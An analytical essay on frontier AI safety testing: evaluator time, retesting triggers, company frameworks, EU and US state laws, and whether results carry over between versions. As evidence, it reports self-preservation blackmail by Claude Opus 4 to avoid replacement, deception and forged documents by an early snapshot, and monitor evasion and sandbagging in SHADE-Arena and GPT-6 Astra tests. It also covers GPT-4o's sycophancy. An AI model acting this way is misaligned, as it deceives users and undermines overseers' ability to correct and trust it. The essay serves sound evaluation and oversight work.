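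Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs. Charnock and colleagues point to the benefits of letting evaluators see the probabilities behind a model's answers. Evaluators who have these probabilities don't need to ask the same question as many times, and using them also reduced noise in tests of checkpoints. However, sharing them increases the risk of revealing details of the model's design.

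#### Tests that are ready to run

Reusable software matters most when access is short. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that getting one existing benchmark to run could take a person-week without shared software. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, so at that rate a single tester who started set-up on the first day would not have finished before access ended. AISI's Inspect framework lets testers do most of this work before they get access to a model, and optstop can be added to it with a few lines of configuration.

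Government institutes are also trying to share more of their methods. AISI (2026) reports that the international network it belongs to has finished its first guidance on best practice, intended for the growing number of outside evaluators. Common rules could also save time on negotiation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and testers follow emerging standards such as AEF-1 instead of working out terms for every test, and that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

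Developers reuse old tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the model against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated attacks. Repeating an old jailbreak takes almost no expert time and can reveal that a fix has stopped working, but it can't find new attacks.

Reusing a test also depends on keeping it secret, because a developer that has seen the questions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tasks. Google has piloted a technical solution with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in which, according to Google DeepMind staff quoted by MINT, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A test protected in this way should stay useful for more releases, so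 the expert hours spent writing it can be spread over more models.

#### Starting earlier

Starting tests before the launch candidate exists would give evaluators far more calendar time than any change in software. Heron's developer could give outside evaluators a late checkpoint 28 days before release and the launch candidate in the last week. Experts would have 20 business days with the checkpoint, and the automated tests would run again on the candidate. Anthropic divided its own testing of Mythos 5.1 similarly, using an earlier checkpoint for most of the expert exercises and the final one for automated tests.

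The plan uses more compute because the automated tests run twice, and how well it works depends on how similar the two versions are. An early start is especially useful for open-ended probing of what the model knows. It is much less useful for testing refusals and filters, which developers often change in the last weeks before release. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals on one DNA-screening task changed completely between the versions that SecureBio tested.

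Embedded evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators are to have access similar to employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed interest in doing the same. An embedded team wouldn't have to wait for notice of a release or negotiate access each time, and it could examine checkpoints and internal results months before an outside tester gets a launch candidate.

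Independence is the obvious difficulty with embedded evaluators. NPR found that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote its AI tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the framework with which AVERI began its work, defines four assurance levels. The lowest covers audits over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. Embedded evaluators provide the continuity, but employee-like building access doesn't by itself protect them from deception or commercial pressure.

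Embedding doesn't reduce the number of experts needed and may increase it. Two developers with 57-day gaps could just about share one outside team, but they are unlikely to share an embedded one, because people who work inside two rival companies can carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk even for ordinary outside evaluators. If every large developer had its own embedded team, some of the few dozen organisations in the field might have nobody left for other work.

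A limited release is a cheaper way to gain time. OpenAI gave trusted organisations access to GPT-5.6 13 days, including nine weekdays, before the public release. A tester that already had six weekdays of access, as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, would have 15 by the public release and would spend the last nine on the version customers were about to use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, set a much faster schedule, in which a limited group of organisations would get access first and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

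The extra time is useful only if the developer can still act on the results. SecureBio's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts could have led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards before the public release, but a developer that has already announced a date is under pressure to keep it. A limited release also doesn't protect against dangers that arise before it, such as theft of the weights or the model misbehaving while employees use it.

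#### Covering fewer models

If none of this frees enough time, testers have to choose between testing every model briefly and testing fewer models for longer. A team that works with four developers, each releasing a model every 57 days, could spend 14 days on every model or 28 days on half of them. Either plan would fill 98% of its year. Charnock and colleagues expect testers to find mostly obvious weaknesses in 14 days. Twenty-eight days is long enough for new tests and proper repairs, but the team would leave half the models untested.

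Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change. A minor update might need only simple queries and a little information, while a leap in capability would call for full access to the model's internal workings and comprehensive information about it. Evaluation time could scale the same way, from a few days for a minor update to well over 20 business days for a leap in capability. Developers could also report on a fixed schedule instead of at each release, which would spread the work more evenly.

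Someone has to judge the size of the change before testing, which is difficult because the developer knows most about what it changed but also has an interest in calling a release minor. An outside team could run its automated tests on every model for a day or two and save its experts for models with unexpected scores. This would miss a model whose behaviour got worse while its scores stayed the same, so the team would also need to test some apparently minor releases, chosen at random, for the full 28 days.

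## When a changed model must be tested again

Developers can set triggers in advance so that they don't have to judge the size of every change from scratch. A trigger is a change or a lapse of time that requires new testing under a policy or law. The main kinds are growth in training compute, a measured jump in capability, elapsed time, and a change in how the developer deploys the model. Most policies and laws combine several kinds, because a change that doesn't set off one may set off another.

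### Growth in compute and jumps in capability

Training compute is the easiest trigger to check, since a developer knows how much it has used before running any tests. A compute trigger catches a new and much larger pretraining run, but it misses improvements that need little training, such as a better harness or a larger token budget. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions this problem as a reason for more frequent testing, since advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, and "sometimes without major new training runs".

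Effective compute is a broader measure. It expresses an improvement in performance as the growth in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If Heron's developer doubles its training compute and also makes its methods twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold. But the developer has to test Heron to measure the improvement, so this trigger is closer to one based on measured capability than to one based on the amount of compute used.

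The early company policies chose different ratios. OpenAI's beta framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose a factor of four, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a factor of six. The number of test rounds over a period of growth is:

**rounds = log(total growth) / log(ratio that triggers a test)**, rounded down

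For hundredfold growth, this gives six rounds with OpenAI's ratio, three with Anthropic's and two with Google DeepMind's.

The baseline matters as much as the ratio. Suppose each update multiplies Heron's effective compute by 1.3, and a full assessment is required once it has grown fourfold since the last one. Five updates multiply it by 3.7 and six by 4.8, so the sixth update triggers a full assessment. If the developer compared each update only with the previous one, none would trigger a full assessment, however much Heron's effective compute had grown in total.

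A trigger based on a measured jump in capability catches improvements from any source, including post-training. It requires a screening test of every version, which takes mostly computing time. The test must also have room for higher scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so a successor couldn't score higher. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have been exposed to the flaws during training, so it built a second set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Keeping a capability trigger working therefore takes expert hours as well as computing time.

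Screening can also miss a change in behaviour that doesn't affect the scores. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argues in a November 2026 research paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. If the update made Heron more likely to do this, a screening test with one prompt per conversation wouldn't trigger further testing.

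### Elapsed time and changes in deployment

A time trigger, which requires a new test after a set period, catches gradual improvements that happen without a release. Users find better prompts, and outside programmers build better harnesses, so a model can become more useful to an attacker while its weights stay the same. A fixed date also makes it hard to dispute when a test is due. However, a large jump in capability the day after an assessment may go unexamined until the next one.

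The table compares how many full assessments a developer would run each year. The third column uses the shortest gap between OpenAI's releases in the previous section, and the last row assumes that each release multiplies effective compute by 1.3.

| Trigger for a full assessment | A release every 57 days | A release every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every release | 6.4 | 13 |
| Every three months | 4 | 4 |
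| Every six months | 2 | 2 |
| Fourfold growth in effective compute | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If an assessment takes 28 calendar days, testing every release would occupy one team for about half the year at the slower pace of one release every 57 days, and for the whole year at the faster pace. Testing every six months instead would take 56 days a year at either pace, but some releases would go untested. At the slower pace, three can go on sale between two assessments.

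Changes in deployment matter because the same weights can do more harm with more users, more tools or fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. As access to the model widens, the company depends more on alignment and on controls around the model. Approval to run Heron in a sandbox would therefore be weak evidence that employees could safely use it on real work.

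Each model that reaches the public needs two of these reviews, so the number of reviews grows in proportion to the number of models. But a rule based only on stages wouldn't require a review when a new checkpoint replaces an old one in the same product, because the new checkpoint doesn't enter a new stage.

Monitoring can catch some problems that arise between tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. That overhead depends mainly on how much people use the models, whereas the cost of retesting depends on how many versions there are.

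### Anthropic's move from fixed triggers to Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, called for a full assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements. It also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold, so a model whose effective compute grew fourfold before the next assessment would still have had a 1.5-fold margin (6 / 4).

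The rules proved hard to follow. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams wanted more time to bring out the model's abilities. Some of its evaluations also left out basic techniques for bringing out those abilities. In one area, the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it said it couldn't confidently predict such buffers with its methods.

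In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and better methods. This is the company's own account, and it has a commercial interest in testing less often. Still, the reason fits the experience of outside testers, who had time for automated tests but very little for expert work.

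Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has the last form of the numerical rule. A model first went through a preliminary assessment, which compared it with the last model to have had a full one. Either of two findings led to a full assessment:

- automated tests in dangerous fields showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute
- six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated

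The executive responsible for the policy could also order a full assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic aimed to complete a full assessment and make the resulting decision within about a month. Its staff also had to forecast informally how much further training and better techniques might raise the results before the next round, since a model that passes has to stay safe until then.

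Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no such numbers for testing. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models public on a chosen date, up to 30 days before the report is published. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to present capability and alignment evaluations for every model covered, but it can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

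Two kinds of model need an analysis sooner. The first is a public model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic has 30 days to analyse the internal model, starting when it determines that the model meets this description, which may be some time after employees begin to use it.

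Any other release could be on sale for about seven months before a Risk Report has to include it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after the date that a Risk Report covers, that report comes out 30 days later without the model, and the next one may follow six months after that. Anthropic would still normally publish a system card at release.

Grouping similar models keeps the reports to a manageable length. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is about 60 pages long without its appendix. Most of it covers Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", with about one page on the others. That page is enough only if similar models behave alike.

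The older rule was easier for outsiders to check, at least in principle, because it set a numerical threshold of fourfold growth in effective compute. The newer rule can cover a dangerous change that effective compute wouldn't capture, but it depends on Anthropic's judgement of what is significant. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

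### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the resulting risks in a report on safeguards. It covers frontier models meant for external release, smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and major changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights.

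The framework has two levels of testing. "Scalable evaluations" are mostly automated, and each has an indicator score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives" are more expensive checks, such as red-teaming by experts. The cost of the whole arrangement in calendar time is roughly:

**days of testing = releases × days per screening test + flagged releases × days per full assessment**

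If Heron's developer ships 13 releases a year, screens each in one day and gives two of them a 28-day assessment, testing takes 69 days, compared with 364 if every release gets the 28-day assessment. The saving depends on the screening test catching the two releases that need the longer assessment.

Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs them during development, so testing only at release would be too late. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

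ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified. It criticises the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance that they must reach. A similar vagueness affects the triggers, because "plausible" and "significant" leave OpenAI to decide whether an update needs testing. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, the company said it was rewriting the framework. Its November account of the three stages adds safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and demands stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

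Google DeepMind also replaced numerical thresholds with judgement. Its first framework aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The third version, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A post-training update can therefore trigger a new assessment without any minimum increase in compute.

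### European rules

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code of practice explains in more detail how developers can meet this requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

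The code's safety chapter uses all the main kinds of trigger. During development, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they define in advance. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

After that, a signatory must update its report on the model if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the change. These rules cover unchanged weights in a new harness much more clearly than a compute threshold could.

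Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if nothing relevant about the model has changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. To use this last exception, a developer must compare the two models, including on inexpensive benchmarks, and know enough about the older one. The public gets at most a summary of the reports, so the duties are mainly to test models and inform a regulator.

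The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models (2025) explain who has these duties after a change. Everything a developer does to a model after the same large pretraining run counts as work on one model. Heron's update in May therefore isn't a new model under the guidelines, although it may still require a new assessment. An outside company that modifies Heron generally takes on a provider's duties only if:

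**compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original**

Suppose Heron has a trillion weights and took 10²⁶ operations to train. The limit for a customer would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 6 × 10⁶, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 900,000 times below the limit. Yet fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The compute rule spares small businesses from duties they could hardly meet, but it is a poor way to tell whether a customer's version has become unsafe.

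### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 (2025) mainly requires developers to publish information. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

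The law sets no minimum test and doesn't define when a model counts as "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide this, and they must follow the framework, so any testing rule they include in it becomes enforceable. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

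New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 will require compliance audits from 2028, which can show whether a company kept its promises but not whether those promises were adequate.

It therefore matters which document contains a promise. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the frameworks it uses to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. OpenAI did the same in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and also summarises its safety framework for the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

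A company has a fair reason to separate its ambitious promises from its legally enforceable commitments, since it might stop making such promises if they all became enforceable. But the separation can leave very little for the law to enforce. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

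### Three hard cases

Heron, a hypothetical model, changes three times. In May, the developer replaces its weights after a little more reinforcement learning. In June, the developer leaves the weights unchanged but gives the model a web browser and access to users' email. In July, a customer fine-tunes Heron on the customer's own code.

| Rules | Post-training only | New tools, same weights | Customer's fine-tuned version |
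|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (voluntary) | Publish an analysis if significantly more capable; otherwise wait for the next Risk Report | Probably wait for the next Risk Report | No separate trigger |
| OpenAI, 2025 version (voluntary) | Test if the update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Test if the old assessment no longer fits | Test before offering fine-tuning if the old assessment no longer fits, but not for each customer |
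| Google DeepMind, 2025 version (voluntary) | Reassess after meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Reassess if the product counts as a more capable version | No separate trigger |
| EU code (voluntary to sign) | Reassess before release if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Same | Customer has a provider's duties only above one-third of the original compute |
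| California, and New York from 2027 (binding) | Publish a report if the model is substantially modified | Same, if the developer's criteria include new tools | No duty for a customer that used little compute |
| Illinois, from 2028 (binding) | Compliance audit of the developer | Same | No audit of customers that aren't large frontier developers |

The May update is the easiest to cover, provided someone tests it. Every rule that calls for an assessment or a report depends on how much Heron has changed, and the developer can't know that without at least a screening test. A company that assumed the update was minor could break a rule without realising it.

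Rules about models and rules about deployments can treat the addition of tools in June differently. The weights are the same, so Heron's training compute hasn't grown and a question set without tools would give the same scores as before. But Heron can now read a malicious email and act on it. OpenAI's framework and the EU code both explicitly mention this kind of change. Under SB 53, whether it counts depends on how the developer defines a modified model.

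Tests of the original model have to cover nearly all the risk from the customer's July version. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for this by leaving a safety margin in the assessment, in case someone modified the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or stole it. It also warned that safeguards might be impossible to defend if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation. This supports testing the fine-tuning service and restricting what customers can train, since nobody could fully assess thousands of private versions.

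### A report for each release or for everything at once

California's law and the EU code both require work by the time a model reaches the market. A report at that point reaches customers while they are deciding whether to use the model, and it can describe the safeguards on the actual product. Requiring the assessment before launch also gives the developer a strong commercial reason to finish it, and that reason weakens once the model is on sale.

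But a rule based on releases can miss a developer's most capable models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. During such a pause, no release triggers a report, even if employees are using models far more capable than the public ones.

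Anthropic argues for periodic reports partly because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes before every launch. A periodic report can also assess how models, threats and protections fit together, and Anthropic suggests one analysis could cover a broad category of models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI values the reports for their transparency and hopes other companies will adopt them. It also points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

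Some risks don't come from a single release. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. In an amended prospectus for investors, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

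The statements are compatible, because one concerns a model and the other a company. Still, someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news. Anthropic's periodic report in August hadn't settled the matter either. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR, which saw an unredacted version of the report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

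The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has decided that the company's rate of progress meets the threshold but that the model Mythos 5.2 does not, so it is unclear whether this requirement now applies.

Combining the two kinds of reporting would take a developer much less time than a full assessment at every release. With a release every 57 days, two days of screening for each and a 28-day assessment every six months would take about 69 days a year, compared with 179 for full assessments at every release. The screening results could go into a short report at launch, and the longer assessment could include internal models. This works only if an unexpected screening result leads to a full assessment before release, even when the next scheduled one is only a month away.

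## Relying on an earlier version's results

A developer that screens every release but runs a full assessment only twice a year depends on old results for everything it ships in between. Using one version's results as evidence about another version that nobody has fully tested is called carry-over. Suppose Heron's developer fully assessed version A in March and wants to release version B in May, after a little more reinforcement learning. The argument for relying on the March results is:

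1. B differs from A by a known, small change.
2. Changes like this don't move the tested property past the safety margin, which is the distance between A's result and the danger threshold.
3. If this one did, screening tests would reveal it.
4. So A's full assessment also covers B.

The bounding argument for variants won't help here, because it applies a strong version's results to weaker ones, and a newer version is usually stronger than the earlier one.

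### Small in compute, large in behaviour

Developers usually measure the size of a change by the compute it takes, but a change that takes little compute can alter behaviour a great deal, as fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a case from a real product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

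OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. OpenAI tested the April candidate on questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety tests focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with it. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

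The model generally did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had been more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease.

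The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

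OpenAI's early explanation was that several adjustments, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each adjustment separately had therefore also meant assuming that results would carry over, in this case from the individual adjustments to their combination, and that assumption failed too.

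Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be small. It said one lesson was that no launch is "small", and it planned to announce subtle changes and let volunteers try some updates early.

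A defender of carry-over can reply that developers should describe a change by what went into it as well as its compute. A new reward signal would then count as a large change however briefly the developer trained on it. Anthropic (2025) takes a similar approach in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It treats nearly every newly fine-tuned model as needing at least a partial new alignment audit. The exception is a "patch" that uses less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic doesn't expect to affect alignment. The expected effect on alignment matters more than the compute limit, but judging it requires the same kind of forecast that OpenAI got wrong.

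The GPT-4o update changed how the model treated people, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it made the model better at hacking or biology. An earlier finding that the model lacked a dangerous skill might well have remained true after the update.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Skills can change between checkpoints too. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. That checkpoint couldn't finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a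 newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that partners as well as testers received the newer checkpoint. Anyone who relied on AISI's first report would have wrongly believed that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

It is tempting to conclude that the success rate on The Last Ones doubled. Fisher's exact test shows how weak the evidence for this is. It takes the nine successes in 20 attempts as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally capable checkpoints. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine belong to the first checkpoint is:

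**P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of three or fewer is 0.185, and including splits at least as uneven in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. Two identical checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement is real. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, combining the results from the two simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, still above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Enough additional attempts would bring the p-value below 0.05 if the success rates stayed the same.

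| Attempts per checkpoint | Successes, older and newer | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.04 |

Suppose two checkpoints had true success rates of 30% and 60%. Measured rates would vary around these, so a tester would need about 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 100 attempts could use up to 10 billion tokens.

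However, a high p-value doesn't support carry-over either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60, so the results are consistent both with no change and with an enormous one. The second premise needs evidence that any increase is small enough:

**A's score + largest plausible increase < danger threshold**

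Showing that two versions are similar takes many more attempts than showing that they are very different. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 30%, a tester would need about 260 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point increase with 95% confidence. That would cost far more than assessing the newer checkpoint afresh, so developers can rarely afford to show that two versions are equally capable on long agentic tasks.

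The best reply is to rely on a wide margin instead. If Heron's version A never gets past the first few of the 32 steps, version B can do much better and still be far from finishing. Counting steps also gives more information per attempt than recording only success or failure, so testers might notice improvement before the first complete attack.

Some findings don't need a margin. After the first checkpoint's three successes, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself. Unlike the reassuring finding about the first checkpoint, this conclusion also applied to the newer one, because further training rarely removes a skill unless the developer intends it to.

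The same update can also move a property in opposite directions in different configurations. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its successor, Claude Opus 4, on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitoring model flagging it.

| Configuration | Sonnet 3.7 evaded the monitor | Opus 4 evaded the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning on, monitor can read it | 11% | 0% |
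| Extended reasoning off, separate hidden scratchpad | 16% | 26% |
| No extended reasoning or hidden scratchpad | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better at covert sabotage in two of the configurations, but whenever it reasoned at length it kept mentioning the side task, which exposed the sabotage. A tester who used only the first configuration would have concluded that the newer model was less dangerous. These models differ more than two checkpoints would, but assuming that an update has the same effect in every product would still be risky.

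### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

When a developer repairs a faulty checkpoint before release, it has to argue that the checkpoint's alarming results no longer apply. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions, and it tried to write self-propagating worms and forge legal documents. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against deploying the snapshot even inside Anthropic.

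Anthropic said Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot obeying harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal whatever the consequences. Anthropic had accidentally left out a relevant dataset during training. It restored the data, made several other rounds of changes and considered the fault largely fixed.

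Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios, mainly from an automated tool that probes a model's behaviour, and judged that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other deployed models. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again, but adds that companies that admit no such risks are far worse.

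Anthropic's argument has good support, since the company had found a plausible cause, changed the training accordingly and seen better behaviour in related tests. Apollo's scenarios also contained artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", which made the absolute level of risk uncertain. But if Anthropic's tests differed from Apollo's in some way that mattered, it could have fixed what they measured and left part of the problem in place. Some troubling behaviour did remain in the final model, which blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs of one scenario to avoid being replaced.

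Repeating the original tests would have been the obvious check. Apollo had already built them, so rerunning them would mainly have required computing time, a few days before the release and some expert hours for reading transcripts. A developer that wants to set aside a bad result should have to show that the repaired model passes the test that produced it, because the developer has a commercial interest in believing that the repair worked.

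### What screening tests can detect

The third premise depends on cheap tests. One kind, the regression suite, comes from software engineering. It is a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after every change to find regressions, which are faults that the change introduced into something that used to work. For example, OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models.

A regression suite tests only for faults somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's launch tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. The company can add a test after each incident, but the first release with a new fault will still pass. Open-ended testing by people or automated auditors can catch some of the faults the suite misses, if the developer acts on vague warnings.

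A direct comparison gives both versions the same tasks under the same conditions. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding product. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could also deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. So evidence that the monitors worked on Sol didn't carry over to Astra, even though Astra behaved better overall.

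Testers should rerun the older version too, since old scores may come from different conditions. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research reran its tests on o1 to compare OpenAI's models and got results that differed from those it had published. More capable models schemed more on average, but in several cases a model was significantly worse on some tasks and significantly better on others, so one scheming test is a poor substitute for another.

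#### Answers that get worse while the score improves

An average score can conceal a great deal of change. If Heron's version A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 820, B may have gained 20 answers and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 80. The lost answers are called negative flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) introduced this measure for updates to language models, borrowing it from research on computer vision. When both versions answer the same questions, a standard test of whether the score has really changed uses only the answers that flipped:

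**z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)**

A value more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The first pattern gives 4.5 and the second 1.5. A developer could mistake the second result for evidence that little had changed, even though 180 answers had flipped.

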